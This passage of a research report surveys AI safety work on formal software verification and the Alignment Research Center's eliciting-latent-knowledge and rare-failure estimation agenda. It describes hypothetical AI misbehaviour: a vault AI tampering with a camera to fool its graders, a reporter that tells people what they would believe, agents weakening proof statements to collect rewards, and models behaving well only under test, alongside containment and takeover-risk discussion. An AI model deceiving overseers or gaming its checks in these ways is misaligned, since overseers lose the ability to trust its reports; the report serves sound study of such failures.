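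The cancelled £18 million award is a good argument for staged funding. ARIA had paid only a few small teams to write proposals, so it could spend the rest of the money elsewhere. If it had awarded the whole sum at the start, a new nonprofit would have spent two years developing abilities that commercial models were about to acquire. Davidad's forecast has held up well so far, since general-purpose AI agents wrote and verified the file-compression program described earlier without any special model from ARIA.

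The planned stages deserve only part of the credit, however. Davidad said he stopped because of the general progress of AI, and did not mention anything that ARIA had learned from the first-phase teams. He could have learned as much by waiting. The ability to stop also helps little if nobody thinks of it, and ARIA nearly completed a competition that it expected to have no winner, because its director had not realised that he could cancel it. The cancellation hurt the applicants, who had spent months preparing for an award that no longer existed.

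It is harder to say whether the original goal was a mistake. ARIA accepts that the political half of it, a consensus on gatekeepers, has not emerged. The goal was still not a foolish one to try in 2024, because ARIA hypothesised only that the riskiest models might stay out of public hands, and a modest programme can reasonably prepare for a future that may not happen. But success depended on decisions by governments and AI companies that ARIA could do little to influence, and a technical demonstration in 2027 was always likely to come late.

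The technical half is still largely untested. Dickson and others predicted that nobody could build good enough models of people and biology. ARIA cancelled the second phase of its physical-world applications before it could test this, citing the speed of AI progress. The change of plan therefore doesn't show that the critics were right. It does bring ARIA closer to them in practice, because specifications are easiest to write for software and software needs the smallest world models. Hatfield-Dodds already supported that kind of work but denied that it could replace AI safety research.

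ARIA committed the £18 million to tooling rather than saving it, so the decision was worthwhile only if tooling was the better use. Tooling was fully funded by May 2026. The cybersecurity work is more flexible. ARIA can change each team's target every eight weeks, and it may make no awards in a given quarter.

That flexibility will matter if the reason for cancelling the machine-learning award also applies here. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes several companies that already use AI to verify software and hardware, or plan to. One of them, &Truth, involves Clark Barrett, another co-author of the 2024 paper. If such companies would soon verify the same components anyway, ARIA's counterfactual share will be small. It is likely to be larger for targets that everybody depends on but few customers would pay for, such as proof checkers, which are among ARIA's suggested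 targets.

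## Proofs about software, from seL4 to proofs written by AI

ARIA turned to cybersecurity partly because proofs already work for software. In 1949 Alan Turing wrote about how to check a large program, and researchers have since proved strong guarantees for some important components, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler. Nobody has proved such guarantees for a whole computer system, with its hardware, its users and all its software. For most of that time, proofs for even a small component took years of expert work, but in 2026 language models greatly reduced the work needed.

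### A proof about three lines

Here is a function that a bank might use:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount > balance: return balance
    return balance - amount
```

If a customer asks for more than the account holds, the function leaves the balance unchanged. Otherwise it subtracts the amount. Suppose the bank specifies that a balance starting at zero or above never falls below zero.

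The proof has two cases. If the amount is more than the balance, the function returns the old balance, which isn't negative. Otherwise, subtracting the amount leaves zero or more. These cases cover every possible pair of numbers, so the function meets its specification. In practice, a person or an AI writes the argument in a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, whose small kernel checks every step.

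The proof is valid, but the function could lose the bank money. A customer who withdraws −50 from an account holding 100 ends up with 150. The specification forbids negative balances but doesn't forbid a withdrawal from increasing the balance. If the bank adds a requirement that the new balance never exceed the old one, the proof fails in the second case, because it now needs the amount to be zero or more and nothing ensures that. The failed proof shows the programmer where the bug is.

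The proof also assumed ordinary arithmetic, but many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which allows nothing above 2,147,483,647. If the customer withdraws −2,147,483,648, the new balance is too large to store, and on many machines it wraps round to a huge negative number, which breaks even the bank's original rule. To prove something about a real program, researchers need a *semantics*, a mathematical description of what each instruction does. It serves the same purpose as the world model in the hospital example, but it is much easier to get right because engineers designed the processor and wrote down how it should behave.

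### Twenty person-years for a kernel

seL4, the microkernel whose assumptions the first section listed, shows what such a proof used to cost. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that its developers spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code. They spent 11 more proving it correct and another nine improving the tools they needed for the proof. The proof came to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code.

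The proof rules out classes of bugs that hackers exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The developers also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which program may access what, and that the compiled machine code matches the source, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The kernel is only slightly slower than an unverified rival, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message compared with the rival's 206.

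A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, took less work to verify than the seL4 kernel. Xavier Leroy, at the French public research institute INRIA, built the CompCert compiler and its proof in three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this was partly because a compiler has a short specification, which is that the translated program must behave like the original. A kernel's specification can't be stated so briefly. A compiler also works in separate passes, which Leroy could prove correct one at a time.

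In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs that they had found by testing C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs. CompCert's bugs were only in a part that Leroy had not verified and in the model of the hardware. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its middle stages of compilation, where every other compiler they tested had some.

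### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

Fisher and colleagues write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, a programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to protect vehicles from remote hackers. DARPA first gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the unprotected vehicles, their documentation and source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

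The researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages designed to prevent memory errors. They proved, among other things, that it would discard any message without valid credentials. The attackers spent another six weeks on the new version and failed to break in.

The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a machine like this, so the researchers assumed that some of it would stay insecure. They used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two sealed compartments, one for the verified, security-critical code, including everything that communicates with the ground, and one for unverified software, which consisted of ordinary Linux and a camera application.

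DARPA then gave the attackers full administrator access to the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into it. After six weeks, they had not escaped from it or disrupted the aircraft. They attacked the quadcopter, which had the same design, during a flight. They destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. In later tests on the helicopter, the attacks came from a dishonest maintenance worker and from a camera that arrived already infected. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

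On its own, one team's failure over six weeks would be weak evidence that a cleverer team would also fail. It is more convincing alongside the proofs, because they cover every attack within their assumptions and the attackers had a chance to find false assumptions. But the researchers had verified only a small part of the helicopter that limits the damage the rest can do. The programme assumed the hardware was correct, excluded attackers with physical access until its last phase, and could do nothing about radio jamming.

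### Proofs written by AI

Fisher and colleagues drew several lessons from this period. The first was to avoid verifying code that already exists, because it is easier to write code and its proof together, when programmers can choose designs that are easy to reason about. They also cited a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. In autumn 2026, two AI developers verified existing code on a scale that those experts could not have attempted.

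Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the first project, a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. The partners started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing* open-source software, which means feeding it vast numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library in OSS-Fuzz comes with small test programs that pass these inputs to it. The partners turned the tests into theorems, and for 239 test programs from 123 libraries, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

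According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The theorems cover code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each test program. Rocq's kernel checked all the proofs.

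Some of the theorems were false at first because the libraries had bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude patched these bugs before completing the proofs, so those guarantees apply only to the patched code. Anthropic released the proofs for programs that had needed no changes, along with specifications that Claude had failed to prove, and invited others to check the work.

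Claude took a few weeks for 123 libraries and the seL4 team took 20 person-years for one kernel, but Claude proved much less about each library than the team proved about its kernel. The *withdraw* function would pass a no-crash test even though it gives away money. Programmers call this a logic bug, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

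Google DeepMind's proof about the messaging app Signal, announced in November, is closer to what users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of Signal's core library at the level of machine instructions, without modifying its code. For example, someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust.

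The proof covers a program that exercises the library's one-to-one messaging. It leaves out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and leaks through side channels such as timing, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). The proof revealed no new flaws in the parts it covered.

Smaller teams have produced similar work. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote from scratch, with proofs for six types of processor. The proofs cover timing leaks, which seL4's secrecy proof omits, by showing that the code's running time does not depend on the secrets it handles. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about everything a complete Linux program does on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Fisher and colleagues had listed a reliable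 model of x86 among the field's unsolved problems.

The savings are smaller when the proof needs new ideas. A June presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. The work took 27 working days with Claude's help, about a quarter of the five or six months it was estimated to take without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher at the company, which had worked on HACMS, was surprised by how many difficult steps Claude Code could complete but still had to act as its project manager.

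Some attempts fail outright. The developer of the Fiducia language spent about $3,000 and four days having Claude work on one proof in Rocq. After more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, five of the lemmas were still unproved. Developers are more likely to publish their successes, so failures like this are probably more common than they look.

### When the specification is wrong

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for a language model, because it can keep trying until the checker accepts one. But the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and AI systems often state the wrong theorem.

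*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects measurements of how often AI-written specifications fail to match the code they describe. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but the measurements come from other people's research. When frontier models wrote specifications of real distributed systems, nearly all were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a program called Etcd keeps several computers in agreement, it returned roughly the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd.

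In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those Lean accepted were mistranslated.

An error of this kind can make a false claim provable. Researchers gave one system a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. When the system translated the claim, it added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an impossible assumption lets you prove anything, including this false claim.

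Training can make this worse if developers reward an AI agent for completing proofs, because weakening the statement is often easier than fixing the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues guarded against this by having a person guide the agent that wrote the specifications, then requiring other agents to prove exactly those statements. Asking a second model to review the specification also helps, but not enough. In one set of tests that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the bad specifications.

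A check that takes less work is to run the mathematical model and the real program on the same random inputs and look for differences. This can show that the model misrepresents the code, but someone still has to read the specification and think about what is missing to judge whether the code does what people want.

In a well-known 1979 case against program proofs, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading and discussing it, and that nobody would do that for thousands of dull pages about a program. Proof checkers have largely answered this objection for proofs, but it still applies to specifications, especially one that runs to 26,000 lines.

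### Secure software around a model with unknown aims

The HACMS design is attractive for AI safety because it didn't require anyone to trust the Linux compartment. Developers could put an AI model in a similar compartment. If the software isolating that compartment has no exploitable bugs, even a model that is very good at hacking can't hack its way out. This matters more as models get better at finding flaws, and it is a good reason for an AI safety funder to care about verified software.

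But a camera application can do its job inside a sealed compartment, while an AI agent is useful largely because it can act outside one. Suppose an agent may send emails through a verified gateway that permits only well-formed messages to approved addresses. The proof rules out secret connections to other computers, but the agent could still send an approved colleague a well-formed email full of lies. To block that email, the gateway would need a specification of honesty, which nobody can write.

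A proof about the software that runs a model also doesn't show what the model's aims are. If engineers verified every line of the program that multiplies a network's numbers together, they would know that it computes the network's outputs correctly, but those outputs could still be harmful. The outputs depend on the learned numbers, and researchers have proved only narrow properties of small networks. Making software proofs easier to produce therefore helps to contain a misaligned model and protect other systems from it, but does little to show whether a model is misaligned.

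### Who deserves the credit

AI safety funding contributed almost nothing to the first successes. Public research institutes in Australia and France produced seL4 and CompCert, and the American military paid for HACMS. The institutes and the military all had practical reasons to want secure software.

The 2026 results depend heavily on that earlier work. Nickolai Zeldovich, a co-author of Anthropic's post, and Tej Chajed, a co-author of DeepMind's paper, both helped build FSCQ, a verified file system that academic researchers published in 2015. The proof assistants came mostly from universities, public institutes and industry. The language models came from companies that would have trained them to write code and proofs anyway, because customers value both. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the current enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI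 coding, because people need a way to trust programs that no human has read.

AI safety research did contribute people. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who also co-wrote Anthropic's post, led the 2024 study of compact proofs about small neural networks before working on one of the largest verification projects so far. This is a clear case of interim value, but it is hard to say how much credit a funder could claim. Researchers who can write machine-checked proofs have many other potential employers and might have reached the same project by another route.

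The Beneficial AI Foundation also promotes Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal. DeepMind, which has far more computing power, has now announced proofs of some of the most important properties. This shows how quickly the share of results that depend on such a project can shrink. The foundation's work can still matter for the parts that DeepMind left out.

AI safety money probably brought the fall in the cost of proofs forward by a few months at most. Future grants could have more effect by paying for work that AI companies have less reason to do. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified versions adopted, and creating more benchmarks for writing specifications. The benchmarks look especially neglected. Companies are competing to make proofs cheaper, and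 each improvement increases the number of specifications that somebody has to get right.

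## The Alignment Research Center's search for reliable estimates of rare failures

Even if verified software runs a model exactly as its developers intended, the model may still do something terrible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to estimate the chance of this from a model's structure, including for failures too rare to appear in tests. ARC hopes its estimates will be more trustworthy than test results and much easier to obtain than proofs. It does not expect to prove that a frontier model is safe. The work grew out of the problem of how to find out what a model knows.

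### The guarded diamond

Suppose an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans stop thieves, but others that look just as good tamper with the camera so that it always shows a diamond.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued that the predictor must in some sense know when a camera has been tampered with, because otherwise it could not forecast what that camera will show. They asked how to train a model to report such knowledge when a false report would look equally good to the people grading it.

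The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. But two different kinds of reporter would get all these cases right. A *direct translator* expresses what the predictor has computed in human terms, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and outputs that. Their answers differ only when the person would be fooled, and nobody can supply reliable training answers for those cases. If the graders sometimes err, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their errors.

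ARC looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. A *builder* proposes a training method, and a *breaker* describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject the method.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on cases that people understand | The reporter works out what an ordinary viewer would believe |
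| Have someone operate the vault, try to fool the viewers and then supply the true answers | The reporter simulates a very careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of but misses tricks based on unknown physics |
| Have AI assistants teach people the missing science first | Training a network may be a far cheaper way to gain some knowledge than any science people can follow, so the vault's AI stays ahead |
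| Search directly for the picture of the world that gives people the best predictions | The best picture may contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond, so nobody can use it to answer the question |

The last counterexample resembles MIRI's problem of an AI that is built to produce diamond and then adopts a new theory of physics. In both cases, somebody has to identify a familiar object in an unfamiliar description of the world.

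ARC also held a prize contest for new proposals. One honourable mention in ARC's *ELK prize results* went to a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the video is identical, a human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better why it was difficult. They made more progress on understanding the difficulty, and by 2026 ARC still had no solution.

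The Alignment Research Center had good reason to demand a method that works in the worst case. A method that works on today's models may fail soon after models become better than people at important tasks, and there may be little time to find another. Working on paper also let the center reject an idea without building anything. But this worst-case standard can rule out a method that would have worked on every network anyone will ever train. A proposal that fails may therefore still be useful, though one that meets the standard deserves a lot of confidence.

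### Estimates without proof

In its later work, ARC tries to explain a network's behaviour mathematically, in a form that a program can use. Proof is too strict for this because it must allow for the worst case in every part of the network that nobody can explain. The same requirement limited compact proofs.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggested a weaker kind of reasoning. Unless somebody points out a connection between two events, presume that there is none and multiply their chances:

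P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

Mathematicians reason like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime had no bearing on whether x + 2 is, both would be prime for about one in every (ln x)² numbers. Adding this up to a million gives about 6,200 pairs.

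But the two numbers are related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for other small divisors lowers that chance. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to about 8,200, compared with a true count of 8,169.

The same presumption can also fail completely. It predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Unlike a proof, an estimate of this kind is always open to revision.

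Christiano and his colleagues wanted a program that could reason like this about anything. Their *heuristic estimator* would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. A proof checker gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, but the estimator would always give a number and revise it when given a new argument. They listed six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that had all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explored a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

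The plan relies on ARC's *no-coincidence principle*, the belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation of this kind. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously. However, ARC could not find a simple argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns grids filled with 1s and −1s, even though mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true.

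### Three one-in-a-million conditions

In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's behaviour better than random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where developers have a *catastrophe detector*, a program that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They want to know how often the detector would be triggered, so that they can train the model to trigger it less often. Random sampling is far too slow for this if catastrophes are rare.

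Suppose the detector raises the alarm only when three conditions hold at once. Each holds one time in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/10¹⁸

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to find this out. Someone who understands the structure can estimate the probability of each condition with about a million trials, or three million in total, and then multiply the three estimates.

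This reduction in trials is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If some hidden cause triggers all three together one time in a billion, the true risk is a billion times the estimate, and three million trials would probably not reveal it. Layered safeguards have the same weakness. ARC therefore needs an explanation of the model that would include any such cause. The explanation might be as long as the model itself, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand it, so a program would read it.

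### Matching random samples

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that for every type of network there is an estimation program that, given a suitable explanation of any particular network of that type, is at least as accurate as random sampling in about the same computing time.

To state this precisely, let M be the network, θ the numbers it learned in training and π the explanation, which may be about as long as θ. The network's input has two parts, c and x. The estimator G has to predict the network's average output over all x for a given c, and its error must satisfy

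E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

Here E_c and E_x are averages over random values of c and x, and Var_x measures how much the output varies with x. The left side is the estimator's average squared error. The right side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs of the network, and the estimator is allowed about as much time as those runs would take. If ε is 0.01, the estimator has to match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 runs. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, the typical error would be half a percentage point.

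ARC included c, which is random, so that the explanation has to help with many different questions about the network. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC also requires the estimator to be *mechanistic*, which roughly means that it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 random inputs all give 1. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs as 1 but keep an estimate of 0 for the rest until it is given an explanation of why the network outputs 1. This refusal to generalise from samples is useful when a model might behave well only in tests.

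ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Banning random numbers would not work, because an estimator is allowed to choose at random which parts of a network to examine. Banning only sampling of the whole network would be too weak, because a program could build some complicated object out of the network, take 100 samples of that object and assume that they were typical. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal overview, instead lists forbidden assumptions.

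This is a serious gap because a program that only took random samples would meet all the other requirements, so everything new in the principle depends on the undefined word. ARC can prove that a particular estimator is accurate, but nobody can prove or refute the principle itself until the word is defined.

The reasoning behind the conjecture is still plausible. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and, by a simple argument, should output 1 on 50% of inputs, but actually does so on 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Such a difference must have a cause. Perhaps parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them.

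ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than random sampling will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, as trained networks have. Merely matching sampling would not make AI safer. Somebody would also have to find the explanation. In another version of the principle, a second program builds it while the model trains, which would roughly double the cost of training. *Competing with sampling* points out that this would be a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe, although a developer in a close race might disagree.

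### What ARC can estimate so far

ARC's first large experiment came before the principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models various types of random text, such as fragments of Python code, and estimated how often each model would produce a particular *token*, a word or piece of a word. They chose tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates with about four billion runs. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

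Some of the methods searched for inputs that would produce the rare token, then corrected the estimate for that search. ARC was more interested in a method that used the model's internal state just before the output. This method split each recorded state into two uncorrelated parts and assumed the parts were independent. It then combined every first part with every second part, so 65,536 states yielded about four billion combinations.

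Both approaches beat plain sampling, but searching for inputs worked better than combining states. Wu and Hilton remained interested in combining states because a search fails when bad inputs are too hard to find. For example, a model might misbehave only if a cryptographic scrambling of its input produces a certain code. Researchers could estimate how common such inputs are by treating the scrambled results as random, even though they could not find one. Developers also search for bad inputs and train on them already, so a method that needs no search might prevent failures they currently miss.

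Parulekar and Liu (2026), working outside ARC, have since taken up the same task in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They criticised the presumption of independence in ARC's method because two parts of a model's state can be uncorrelated and still be related. In practice, this mostly led the method to overestimate the probability of rare outputs. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but ARC's method could still do better when underestimates counted much more. Overestimating is the safer error in a safety test, but the presumption of independence doesn't guarantee that errors will be in that direction.

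ARC's clearest success came in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a simple type of network whose weights are still random, as they are before training. They estimated the network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

Their method is called *cumulant propagation*. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus shows that its average output after the ReLU function is 0.399. Cumulant propagation does a similar calculation for whole layers. It starts with the *cumulants* of the inputs, which are numbers that summarise their distribution, and calculates how each layer changes them. The simplest cumulants are averages, the next describe how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together, and higher ones measure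 departures from a bell curve. Tracking higher cumulants usually improves the estimate but takes longer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network with a fixed number of layers and n neurons in each, their method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof is for polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 in networks with four. In networks with eight, the versions that tracked the highest-order cumulants began to lose to sampling.

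The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities as low as one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,700 random runs. It beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower than that. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

By the standards used here, this is an asymptotic result. The theorem is about the average error over random networks as they become very wide, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network. The restriction to untrained networks matters even more, because any dangerous abilities or aims would come from training. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees don't cover partly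 trained networks.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use an explanation of learned structure. It adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

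Structure can be impossible to see in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except what it outputs for each input. If a network's learned numbers were scrambled like this, analysing them would not uncover the structure. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he had come to doubt that the plan could work. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to include this as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also count as a brute fact, the explanation will not reveal whether the model behaves well only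 until it has a chance to do otherwise. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts could be left unexplained.

He also doubted that a search for explanations would focus on the right things. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. The search might use all its available compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

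Another objection concerned explanations based on goals. A short explanation of the world has to include some of these. For example, people expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But "the vault's AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

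ARC gave bolder answers in 2026 than it had while Matolcsi was there. It now holds that everything a network computes has an explanation, and that only facts about the data can be accepted without one. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing its queen hurts a chess-playing network's chances against a given opponent more accurately than by playing test games. ARC would also prefer explanations to rely on the simplest facts about the data that suffice. An explanation could assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", which is simple, but not that the model always behaves well, which is about as complicated as the model itself.

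ARC no longer thinks the search requires deciding which behaviour deserves an explanation. It wants to build up a single explanation of the whole model during training, and the estimator could use extra computing time on details that the explanation leaves out. ARC accepts part of the objection about goals. If a model builds another AI, ARC's methods do not guarantee that the new AI will be safe.

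These answers make the plan easier to test, since ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the behaviour a brute fact. They also make it more ambitious, and no worked example on a trained network supports them yet. Dmitry Vaintrob, another critic, doubted that connections between otherwise independent parts are the right basis for explaining neural networks. He thought ARC should develop its mathematics through closer contact with real networks, as the best theories in physics developed through contact with particular physical systems. The 2026 result is evidence for ARC's approach on random networks, where the parts are close to independent, but much weaker evidence about trained ones.

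### The return to the diamond

ARC hoped that explanations would also solve the original problem through *mechanistic anomaly detection*. In training, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If a new plan would produce the same picture for a different reason, the system should raise an alarm, even if nobody knows the reason.

*A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned this idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Its author could not explain how the idea would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either, though many colleagues were still optimistic.

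This also weakens the rest of the plan, because estimating how often a catastrophe detector would raise the alarm is useful only if the detector recognises catastrophes. A detector that accepts a fake diamond might almost never raise the alarm, and an accurate estimate of that tiny rate would be falsely reassuring. ARC's best results therefore address the part of the problem that remains once somebody has a good detector.

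In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and said he would spend most of the next six months on this research. He thought it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less likely than not that finding them is practical. He estimated about a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Matolcsi had earlier estimated a roughly zero chance that the ambitious plan would work.

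Christiano estimated that a few more years of ARC's work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He also thought that if the agenda was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If he was right, the next year of work could settle much of the disagreement, which should interest a funder who shares Matolcsi's doubts.

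### Who used the work

Researchers outside ARC have used the 2021 problem more than any of ARC's theorems. EleutherAI, an open research group, made it a project, described in the group's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) then turned it into a repeatable experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

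Mallen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple programs that read a model's internal state, on questions that mentioned Alice. They tested whether the probes could find the right answers when the model was giving Bob's wrong ones. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those it was trained on. An anomaly detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions scored 0.95 at distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

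These results are encouraging because they suggest that the direct translator is often easy to find in practice. But they do not answer ARC's worst-case argument, since the researchers knew all the right answers and nothing in the training rewarded the models for encoding information in ways a probe could not detect.

Newer work still uses ARC's terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses "direct translator" and "human simulator" to describe its aim. Its method trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the 2021 report as a motivation for training a second personality inside a model to reveal what the first one knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) provides a public benchmark of models that keep secrets, though ARC may have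 influenced it less.

Some of this would have happened without ARC. The 2021 report acknowledged that many researchers had described similar problems over the previous decade, and it claimed credit mainly for a more precise account. That account was still a contribution, because its two imaginary reporters made it easy to explain why good answers on known cases are not enough. Other researchers could also build experiments around the distinction between the two reporters.

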